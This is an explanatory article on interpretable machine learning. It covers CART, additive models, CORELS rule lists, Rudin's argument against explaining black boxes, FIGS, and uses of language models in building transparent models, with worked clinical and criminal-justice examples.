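# Transparent Predictive Models Built with Language Models, as an Alternative to Explaining Black Boxes

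## Transparent models, explanations of opaque models, and where language models come in

A predictive model is a procedure that takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and returns a prediction, such as the chance of a serious injury. In machine learning, a program derives this procedure from past cases with known outcomes. A transparent model is one whose complete calculation is short and simple enough for a person to follow, such as a few rules, a small decision tree, or a sum of simple terms. Researchers also call these models "interpretable by design" or "glass-box". An opaque model, or black box, is too large or complicated for anyone to follow. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of learned numbers, are opaque, and so are forests that average hundreds of trees. Opaque models have often predicted better, and since about 2022 researchers have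 used language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, to help close the gap. The practical question is whether a transparent model can replace an opaque one where errors have serious consequences.

### One decision, made two ways

Emergency departments see many children who have hit their heads, and very few of them have a dangerous brain injury. A computed tomography (CT) scan will find the injury, but it exposes the child to radiation. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) cites an estimate of one radiation-induced cancer for every 313 head CT scans in children, and only about 5% of the scans find an injury. So doctors want to know which children can safely go without a scan.

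In *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries*, Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues (2009) followed 42,412 children in 25 North American emergency departments and derived two short rules, one for children under two and one for older children. The rule for children under two has six criteria: normal mental status, no scalp swelling except on the forehead, no loss of consciousness lasting five seconds or more, no severe mechanism of injury, no skull fracture that the doctor can feel, and normal behaviour according to the parents. A child who meets all six is at very low risk and normally doesn't need a scan.

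A ten-month-old who has fallen off a bed and has a swelling above one ear, but is otherwise well, fails one criterion, the swelling. A doctor can see which criterion it was and feel the scalp again to check whether the swelling is really above the ear or nearer the forehead. The doctor can also see that the result only places the infant outside the group in which the study found scans unnecessary, and does not establish that the infant needs one.

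Zou, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *A deep neural network framework to derive interpretable decision rules*, trained an opaque model on data from 1,429 infants in the same study. All had been scanned, and 122 had a brain injury. The model combines several neural networks, each of which passes 24 features through four layers of 50, 40, 30 and 20 units and has roughly 5,000 adjustable numbers. To explain the model, they shuffled one feature at a time among the infants, for example giving each infant another's age, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Nine features passed a significance test, including age, altered mental status, and the size and location of any swelling.

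For the ten-month-old, the network gives a probability, and the explanation shows that the location of a swelling matters across the whole group. It does not show whether this swelling raised this infant's probability, or by how much. Zou and colleagues concede that their test cannot measure how much a feature raises or lowers the risk. A doctor could change one input and run the network again, but would get only another output, not the calculation behind it.

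Some explanation methods address single patients. *Diagnostic and prognostic applications of machine learning in paediatric traumatic brain injury* (Nkabinde, Laher and Jarvis, 2026) recommends one of them, SHAP, for future models in this field. SHAP divides one prediction into an amount for each feature. This is closer to what the doctor wants, but the amounts still come from a second calculation applied to the model's own.

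Short rules remain the usual choice at the bedside. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) say this is because clinicians can apply them with mental arithmetic or a quick look at the chart, and experts can audit them fully and amend them.

### Explanations, surrogates and size

The shuffling test and SHAP both produce post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method describes an opaque model's behaviour after training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a post-hoc explanation is an approximation and may misdescribe how the model reached its output, whereas the explanation of a transparent model is exact because it is the model. During the 2010s, critics of post-hoc methods used this difference to make a general case against explaining black boxes.

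A surrogate is a transparent model fitted to an opaque model's outputs instead of the true outcomes. Its fidelity is how closely it matches those outputs. If the hospital keeps using the opaque model and relies on the surrogate to explain it, the surrogate's explanation is wrong wherever the two models' outputs differ. How well the surrogate predicts injuries matters much more than its fidelity if the hospital replaces the opaque model with it.

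A surrogate can also be faithful but too long for a clinician to take in at a glance. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in an analyst's version. A statistician can still test a formula of 128 terms.

Length matters just as much for models that people think of as readable by nature. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposed a strict test called simulatability, under which a person should be able to take the inputs and the model and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. No family of models passes this test automatically, and Lipton noted that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a decision tree with 255 splits, each a test that sends cases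 left or right, can sort patients into 256 groups with only eight tests per patient. Anyone can follow one patient through the tree, but nobody can hold all of it in mind to notice a branch that makes no medical sense. For this reason, *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) measured a tree's interpretability by its total number of splits, and compared small trees that a person can memorise with a forest of 100 trees.

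Additive models are a partial exception. They sum one separate contribution per feature, and *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes each contribution as a lookup table. For a patient, a reader would look up age in one table and blood pressure in the next, then add up the entries. With thirty tables the sum is tedious to do by hand, but the reader can still understand and check each table on its own.

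Researchers can also measure simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the reader sees one case with its output and predicts the output for a changed input. Studies with human readers are slow, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. The paper warns that these models can bypass the explanation they are supposed to test.

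### How a tree chooses a split

The usual method for growing a decision tree is CART, short for classification and regression trees. It starts with all the patients in one group and looks for the yes/no test that best separates the injured from the uninjured. The best test is the one that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is.

Suppose four of ten patients are injured. If we code injured as 1 and uninjured as 0, the average is 0.4. If we measure impurity by squared error, each injured patient contributes (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and each uninjured patient contributes (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16. The total is 4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16 = 2.4.

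The test "did the patient lose consciousness?" might split the ten patients into two groups of five. In the "yes" group, four patients are injured, so the average is 0.8 and the error is 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.8. In the "no" group, nobody is injured and the error is zero. The split reduces the total error from 2.4 to 0.8, a decrease of 1.6. A useless test that left two injured patients in each group would give an error of 1.2 per group, so the total would not decrease.

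CART computes this figure for every available test, keeps the best one, and then repeats the search inside each new group until it reaches a stopping point, such as a maximum depth. A new patient follows the tests down to a final group, or leaf, and the prediction is that leaf's average, which is 0.8 or 0 in the example. For classification, programs usually use Gini impurity, which ranks splits in the same order as squared error when outcomes are yes/no. The search is greedy, meaning that CART takes the best split available now and never goes back to check whether a worse first split would have led to a better tree.

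### Fitting, testing and scoring

One uninjured patient is still in the group of five. If that patient is the only one born in March, a split on month of birth would remove the remaining error, but it would not help predict outcomes for the next ten patients. Fitting accidents of the data in this way is called overfitting. The standard guard against it is held-out testing, in which the modeller fits the model without some of the cases and then scores it only on those. Zou and colleagues did this ten times, holding out a different tenth of the infants each time, a procedure called cross-validation.

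Testing on held-out cases can't reveal a fault in how the data were collected, because those cases share the fault. Feng and colleagues found such a fault in a model they built from the notes of children with head injuries. Their first version scored very well and gave a large weight to "brain bleed". The clinicians on the team noticed the problem when they read the model, because doctors normally learn of a brain bleed from the scan that the model was meant to help them decide whether to order. Many of the children had arrived from another hospital with the diagnosis already made.

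That model is a weighted sum, which is a common form of transparent model, like rules and trees. Its final version has five yes/no inputs: loss of consciousness (weight 1.58), altered mental status (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08) and normal gait (−0.22). A child who lost consciousness, has a headache and walks normally gets 1.58 + 0.25 − 0.22 = 1.61 from these three. Logistic regression is the standard way to fit such a sum to a yes/no outcome. It adds a constant and converts the total s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), so a weight of 1.58 multiplies the odds of injury by about 4.9.

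Ridge regression, the usual choice when the outcome is a number, finds the weights that minimize the squared error plus a penalty, which is a constant, λ, times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ pulls all the weights towards zero, which limits overfitting when there are many inputs or when they overlap. Ridge regression rarely removes an input altogether, so a model with 600 inputs remains long.

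A yes/no rule's sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. When Kuppermann and colleagues tested the rule for children under two on 2,216 new patients, it caught all 25 with an important injury, a sensitivity of 100%, though with so few cases the true value could be as low as 86%. It cleared 1,176 of the other 2,191, a specificity of about 54%. The rule for older children caught 61 of 63 patients with an important injury.

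Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is misleading when injuries are rare. The neural network of Zou and colleagues was 91.5% accurate, but 1,307 of the 1,429 infants had no injury, so predicting "no injury" for every infant would have been just as accurate. With the cutoff at a probability of 0.5, the network's sensitivity was 3.4%, meaning it identified about four of the 122 injured infants. Nkabinde and colleagues found the same weakness elsewhere in their review, where four other algorithms for deciding which low-risk children to scan were no more accurate than predicting "no injury" for every child.

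A lower cutoff would catch more of the infants and clear fewer. To judge a model apart from its cutoff, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The patients in the one-split tree above form 24 pairs of one injured and one uninjured patient. The tree ranks 20 pairs correctly and ties on four. A tie counts half, so the AUC is 22/24, or 0.92. The network's AUC was 0.78, which is respectable and more informative than either 91.5% or 3.4%. These figures don't settle whether the rule or the network is better, because the rule predicted serious injury among all the children, while the network predicted any brain injury visible on a scan among the children who were scanned.

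### Text as input

Much of the important information about a case is in free text, such as a nurse's note, but decision trees and additive models need features. The oldest solution is to count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Good" is a 1-gram and "not good" is a 2-gram, which captures the negation that the 1-gram misses. Anyone can read a model built on n-grams, but there are too many possible n-grams. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, point out that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² different 3-grams. In one set of financial news sentences, 91% of the 3-grams in the training data occurred only once, and a model can learn almost nothing from a phrase that occurs once.

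Language models handle this far better. They turn a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But no single number in the list means anything to a reader, so even a short sum over an embedding is opaque.

The other way to use a language model is through a prompt, a written instruction or question to which it produces a written reply. A doctor could paste in the notes and ask whether to scan the child, and why. The prediction then comes from an opaque model again. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, warn that the reasons a language model gives are prone to hallucination, meaning they may be fluent but baseless, especially when the model produces them after its answer.

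### Four places for a language model

Researchers have instead put the language model to work around a transparent one.

A language model can help only during fitting. In the 2022 work by Singh and colleagues, the decision-tree algorithm CART might pick the phrase "not good" to split a set of film reviews. A program then prompts a language model for 100 similar phrases and discards those that make the split worse. The finished tree checks a review for a short list of phrases, such as "bad", "poor" and "dull".

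A language model can answer questions at prediction time. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), Benara, Singh and colleagues replaced the unreadable numbers of an embedding with answers to questions such as "Does the input mention time?", coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Feng and colleagues' five inputs are also yes-or-no answers, which a language model gives after reading the child's notes.

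A language model can read a finished predictive model and comment on it. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes how a language model can go through an additive model one graph at a time. This works because each graph has a short text description, which a black box lacks.

A language model can also write the predictive model itself. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) give a language model up to 100 labelled examples at a time from a table of data and ask it for one rule, written as a short piece of code. Before asking for each further rule, they give more weight to the examples that the existing rules get wrong. The median number of rules in the resulting sets is between 4.5 and 13.5, depending on the set-up.

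| Role of the language model | What runs on a new case | Opaque component in the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Helps during fitting | A small tree or a sum of stored weights | None |
| Answers questions at prediction time | The language model, then a short sum | The language model |
| Reads a finished model | The transparent model | None in the prediction; any commentary has an opaque source |
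| Writes the model | A few lines of code | None |

"None" describes the system in use, not how it was built. Nobody can trace why a language model proposed one rule over another, but anyone can read the rule, and anyone with data can test it.

Question answering is the only opaque step between the patient and the prediction, and it is narrower than an opaque model of the whole decision. A doctor cannot see why the language model answered "yes" to "loss of consciousness", but can check the answer against the note. A wrong answer corrupts both the prediction and the explanation, so Benara and colleagues require a language model strong enough to answer the chosen questions accurately. With only five questions, the doctor can instead answer them at the bedside without the language model, although the predictive model's weights were still fitted using the language model's answers.

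## 2012 to 2019: additive models, rule lists and the argument against explaining black boxes

Transparent models became much more accurate before anyone used language models to build them. Most of the progress in the 2010s came in additive models and rule lists. By 2019 this progress was the main evidence for the wider argument that hospitals, courts and banks should replace their black boxes instead of explaining them.

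### One curve per feature

An additive model predicts with a formula of this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The x's are the features of a case, E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f depends on only one feature. The function g, called the link function, puts the expected outcome on a scale where adding makes sense. For a yes/no outcome, g is usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as in logistic regression. Logistic regression is the special case where every f is a straight line. In an additive model, an f can also bend, so that, for example, risk stays level until age 50 and then climbs.

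Statisticians have used these models since the 1980s, usually fitting each f as a smooth curve called a spline. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) was the first large-scale comparison of ways to fit them. Boosting with small trees was the most accurate. In 2019, Nori and colleagues released a fast implementation of this approach, the explainable boosting machine.

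Boosting builds a model from many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. In an explainable boosting machine, each tree may use only one feature. Suppose the task is to predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The algorithm starts from the average stay and fits a tiny tree on age, which might show that patients over 65 stay three days longer than predicted. It multiplies the three days by a learning rate, such as 0.01, and so adds only 0.03 days to the prediction for those patients. Then it fits a tiny tree on blood pressure to the errors that remain, adds a hundredth of that correction, and moves to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to age for another round. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01.

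Rotating through the features in small steps matters when features are correlated. Older patients tend to have more chronic diseases, and both age and chronic disease predict a long stay. If the algorithm fitted age completely before fitting diseases, the model would attribute some of the diseases' effect to age. With small alternating steps, the model divides the effect between the two features, and their order makes almost no difference.

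Every tree on age depends only on age, so the sum of those trees does too. One table listing the days to add or subtract for each age can therefore replace thousands of trees. Plotting the table gives a curve. The software also repeats the whole fit on different subsamples of the data and averages the resulting curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) explains that this makes the curves more stable.

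A sum of single-feature curves cannot express an effect that depends on a second feature. For example, cancer may raise the risk of death more in young patients than in old ones. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) adds terms for selected pairs of features, and a reader can view each term as a heat map. Choosing the pairs is difficult because even 46 features form 1,035 of them. The paper's selection method, FAST, first fits all the single-feature curves. For each pair, it then cuts both features once, which sorts the patients into four groups, such as young with cancer and old without, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It tries the possible positions for the cuts and ranks the pairs by their largest reduction in squared error. Boosting then fits terms for the highest-ranked pairs.

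Lou and colleagues compared additive models with pairs to random forests on ten datasets. If the error of an additive model without pairs counts as 1, the model with pairs averaged 0.84 on the five numerical tasks and 0.81 on the five yes/no tasks, against 0.83 and 0.79 for the forests. On a letter-recognition task, the model with pairs did clearly worse, with 8.6% errors against the forest's 6.2%. On a task called Gisette it did better, with 2.9% against 3.3%, but this win is less useful because the model had about 5,000 features and 1,000 pairs to draw on, which is too many plots for anyone to read.

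Nori and colleagues ran their own comparison on five datasets, with every program at its default settings. The explainable boosting machine had the highest AUC, or tied for it, on four. On credit-card fraud it scored 0.975, slightly below boosted trees without the one-feature restriction (0.981) and logistic regression (0.979). On a heart-disease dataset it scored 0.916 against the random forest's 0.890, but this lead is uncertain because the dataset has only 303 patients and Liyanage and Thayasivam got 0.887 from the same kind of model.

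### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known use of these models began with a failure in the mid-1990s. A large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a separate program that learned readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

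The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A hospital that used the prediction to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they could have corrected it, for instance by removing the asthma feature. They still rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, because they couldn't tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned.

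In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) went back to one of the project's datasets with an additive model. The dataset has 46 features and 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They fitted the model to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, a newer and larger task with 195,901 patients for fitting and 100,823 for testing.

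| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. The table doesn't include the 1990s neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues say the networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would make them roughly level with the additive model. On another of the project's datasets, the networks beat logistic regression by far more, 0.86 to 0.77, and the 2015 study didn't test an additive model there.

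A prediction from the pneumonia model is easy to trace. The total starts near −2.2, the log odds of a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else applied, the total would be −0.85, or a 30% risk.

The asthma plot showed a lower risk for asthmatics, as the rules had twenty years earlier. Held-out testing could not have exposed the fault, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the dangerous prediction improved the model's score. The separate plot for asthma exposed it, because a doctor knows that asthma should raise the risk. The plots for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, adds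 that the 1990s rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody had noticed the problem at the time. Another plot revealed that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had recorded normal rates as zero.

An expert can repair the model simply by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the model's average prediction. Caruana and colleagues describe this repair but don't report testing a repaired model. Their dataset could hardly have provided a test, because it doesn't show what happens to asthmatics who go without intensive care, so the new value has to come from medical judgement. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the unrepaired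 version a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care.

This kind of inspection can miss faults. Doctors noticed the problem with asthma because the plot showed it lowering risk. If aggressive treatment had only halved the apparent danger of some condition, the plot would still have shown that condition raising risk, and doctors would probably have accepted it. Large models are also harder to inspect. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, so instead of going through it plot by plot, Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for one patient at a time by how much each added to the risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays. This method explains the patient's prediction exactly, but a fault like the asthma one could remain among the thousands of terms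 that nobody inspects.

### Rule lists with a proof

Additive models suit risks that build up from many small contributions. Where a decision rests on a few sharp criteria, a rule list is shorter. It is a sequence of if–then rules, and the first rule that fits a case decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this example, which predicts whether a person will face a new criminal charge within two years:

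- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

Their algorithm is called CORELS, for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. Instead of searching greedily like CART, it finds the list with the lowest value of

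error + λ × number of rules

where the error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong. With λ = 0.005, a rule earns its place only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the cases.

There are too many possible lists to check one by one. The recidivism data gave about 122 candidate conditions, which can form 1.8 million lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. CORELS avoids checking most of them by using a method called branch and bound. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%, so its score is 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. The program then considers all the lists that begin with a certain pair of rules, and those two rules misclassify 34.5% of the people. Later rules apply only to people whom the first two did not match, so they can't undo these mistakes. Every list that begins this way must score at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so the program discards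 them all without checking them. When no lists remain, the best one found is provably optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS usually finds this list in seconds and takes about ten minutes to complete the proof.

The proof covers only the training data, one value of λ, and lists made from the candidate conditions. It doesn't guarantee the best predictions for new people, and a different kind of model might do better.

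Angelino and colleagues compared their lists with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, of whom 46% faced a new charge within two years. Over ten rounds of cross-validation, lists almost identical to the one above were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time when a medium or high score was counted as a "yes". The difference is well within the variation between rounds. Random forests and seven other algorithms did no better.

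COMPAS's 130 inputs did not measurably improve accuracy over age, sex and prior offences. But both results are modest, because predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The comparison also slightly favours the rule lists, because CORELS fitted them to Broward County's own records, while experts designed COMPAS for wider use.

The list was also no fairer than COMPAS. Both wrongly predicted a new charge much more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. A likely reason is visible in the list, which uses prior offences and youth. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6). A court can debate whether those are acceptable grounds for a prediction, which it cannot do with a secret formula.

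### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on CORELS, built a general argument from results like these. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; final version 2019) argued that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, that opaque models are seldom more accurate on structured data, and that they are hard to correct even with an explanation. If all of this is true, explaining a black box reduces safety and brings no benefit.

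**Explanations cannot be fully faithful.** Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong" because one that always matched the opaque model would make that model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can approximate COMPAS scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

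This argument is convincing against surrogates presented as showing how the whole model works, but it is too strong for narrower statements. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of an opaque model, and the bank can check it by running the model again. Rudin answers that many such changes exist and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant. That is a fair complaint about how useful the statement is, but it doesn't make the statement less accurate. Lipton also points out that an explanation can help without describing the calculation, as when a diagnostic model shows a doctor similar past cases.

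**Interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes.** Rudin limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features, roughly a table whose columns a specialist would recognise. Besides the recidivism result, the evidence includes a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models predicted just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, finding errors in the data and fitting again improved the predictions much more.

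Rudin offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. A finite dataset usually can't single out one best model, and many different models come close to the best accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model too. But the argument gives no way to know in advance whether a particular dataset has such a set, or whether anyone can find the simple model in it. On Lou and colleagues' letter task, an additive model with every possible pair still made 40% more errors than a forest. The argument also needs a number for "close to the best", because a loss of one percentage point may be negligible in a contest but may mean missed injuries in a large hospital system. The claim is therefore a strong default for tabular data that still has to be tested each time, and researchers who later measured the gap have treated it that way.

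Rudin's weaker policy proposal, which fits this reading, would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stronger proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

**Explained black boxes are hard to correct.** When a prediction looks wrong, the user has to check both the black box and its explanation. Users also struggle to combine the prediction with information the model lacks. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and a judge who could read the formula would see that and allow for it. Long input forms also lead to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

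The pneumonia case supports Rudin here. The researchers knew how to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, but didn't know what other patterns to look for. Post-hoc explanations can identify some of them. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", printed on images from a certain type of machine, and concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed this. A short transparent model still has the advantage that a reader can check all of it.

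### What counts as interpretable

In 2016, before Rudin wrote, Lipton had raised the more basic problem that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties and often claimed it for a model without defining it. A linear model has readable weights, for example, but their meaning depends on which other features the model includes. Lipton notes that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads such a weight correctly may still draw a false conclusion about vaccines. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their curves, which show correlations and may change when the modeller adds or removes a feature.

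Rudin agrees that no single definition will do and asks for one suited to each field. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim about accuracy harder to test, because a broad enough definition can admit almost any model. Rudin's main example for images is a neural network that identifies birds by comparing patches of a new photograph with patches of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. A person can see which patches matched and how much each match counted. But the network fails Lipton's test of simulatability, because the similarities come out of many layers of learned numbers and nobody can work through the whole calculation. Its predictions are easier to question than an ordinary network's, but it isn't transparent in the way a rule list is.

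### The gap on text

Rudin excludes raw data, such as image pixels and speech recordings, from the claim about accuracy, and accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance there. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a curve or rule about one is useless even if it is easy to read.

Single words carry meaning, so an additive model of text can give each word a weight, but there are too many combinations of words for the methods that worked on tables. Lou and colleagues designed FAST for up to thousands of features. Millions of features form trillions of pairs, and they considered testing all of them almost intractable. CORELS needs a list of candidate conditions before it starts, and it took ten minutes on lists of about a hundred.

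Transparent models could use text if people first turned it into features. The New York grid data included free-text repair tickets, and Rudin's team built meaningful features from the data over repeated rounds of interpretation and reprocessing. Someone had to repeat that work for each new problem. Neural networks learned their own features from the raw words and predicted far better, but people couldn't read those features. By 2019 a transparent model could usually compete with a black box on tables with sensible columns, but for text such as doctors' notes, someone had to create the columns first.

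## 2022 to 2025: sums of small trees grown together

Single decision trees still often predicted worse than forests on tabular data. Tan and colleagues attributed part of this gap to the fact that a single tree represents sums inefficiently. They developed FIGS (Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums), which grows several small trees at once and adds their outputs. They released it in 2022 and published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025.

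### Why a single tree repeats itself

Suppose a score rises by one point if X1 is positive, and by another point if X2 and X3 are both positive. As a formula, this is

y = 1[X1 > 0] + 1[X2 > 0] · 1[X3 > 0]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A tree with one split can award the point for X1, and a tree with two splits can award the point for X2 and X3. A single tree that does both jobs needs five splits. After splitting on X1, it has to test X2 and X3 among the cases where X1 is positive, and then test them all over again among the cases where it isn't.

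Because of this duplication, a single tree that reproduces a sum of independent trees generally needs at least as many leaves as the product of their leaf counts. Here that is 2 × 3 = 6 leaves, which takes five splits. Five trees with three leaves each have 15 leaves in total, but the equivalent single tree has 3⁵ = 243.

A tree like that is hard to read and also predicts worse. The algorithm fits each copy of the subtree to only some of the cases, so the averages in its leaves are noisier. Every extra split also gives the algorithm another chance to pick an irrelevant feature.

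### How FIGS grows the trees

FIGS uses the same test for a good split as CART, but it can place the split in any of several trees. It repeats these steps:

1. Compute the residual of every case, which is the true outcome minus the sum of the current trees' outputs.
2. In every leaf of every tree, find the split that most reduces the squared error of the residuals. Do the same for a possible new tree, whose root contains all the cases.
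3. Make only the best of all these splits.
4. Give each new leaf the value of its parent plus the average residual of the cases in it. The root of a new tree has the value zero.
5. Stop when the model reaches a maximum number of splits, counted across all the trees.

To make a prediction, a person follows the case down each tree and adds up the values of the leaves where it ends.

In the formula above, for example, three of the eight combinations of positive and non-positive X1, X2 and X3 score 0, four score 1, and one scores 2.

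At the start there are no trees, so the residuals are the scores. A split on X1 reduces the squared error by 2, while a split on X2 or X3 reduces it by 0.5. So FIGS splits on X1, and the two leaves get the values 0.25 and 1.25.

In each of these leaves, the residual is 0.75 for the case where X2 and X3 are both positive and −0.25 for the other three. CART would have to split one of the leaves on X2, which reduces the error by 0.25. FIGS can instead start a new tree with the same split, which reduces the error by 0.5 because it applies to all eight cases rather than four. Splitting on X3 would work equally well. The new tree's leaves get the values −0.25 and 0.25.

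All the remaining error is in the leaf where X2 is positive. Splitting this leaf on X3 removes the error, whereas adding a third tree that splits all the cases on X3 would remove only half of it.

| Step | Best split in an existing leaf | Best split as a new tree | What FIGS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No leaves yet | X1, reduces error by 2 | Starts a tree on X1 |
| 2 | X2, reduces error by 0.25 | X2, reduces error by 0.5 | Starts a tree on X2 |
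| 3 | X3, reduces error by 1 | X3, reduces error by 0.5 | Extends the tree on X2 |

The finished model has three splits and makes no errors. For a case with all three features positive, the trees give 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. For a case with none positive, they give 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Adding a constant to every leaf of one tree and subtracting it from every leaf of the other would not change the predictions, so only differences between leaves of the same tree are meaningful. The negative leaf therefore doesn't mean that anything lowers the score.

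The modeller chooses the maximum number of splits by cross-validation, by deciding how long a model users can tolerate, or by both. Tan and colleagues note that cross-validation alone tends to select larger models.

FIGS is slower than CART because a split in one tree changes the residuals in all the others, so the algorithm has to search their leaves again. CART searches each leaf only once, since a split elsewhere in the tree doesn't affect it. With d features, n cases and m splits, the worst-case running time grows as O(dm²n²) for FIGS and O(dmn²) for CART. These differ by a factor of m, so a model with 15 splits could take roughly 15 times as long to fit. Tan and colleagues consider the slowdown minor, since a readable model has few splits.

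### Other ways to add trees

Boosting also adds trees together, but it adds a whole tree at a time and never extends an earlier one. If an early tree mixes two unrelated effects, later trees can only correct its predictions. A random forest grows each tree independently on a resampled copy of the data, so every tree has to model the entire outcome and ends up with duplicated subtrees.

Backfitting, a method from the 1980s, cycles through the components of a sum and refits each one to whatever the others leave unexplained. But the modeller has to decide beforehand how many components there are and which features each may use. FIGS determines both from the data, because it compares candidate splits across all its trees each time it adds one. Backfitting can still be used to readjust the leaf values of a finished FIGS model, although Tan and colleagues found in simulations that this usually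 changed them very little.

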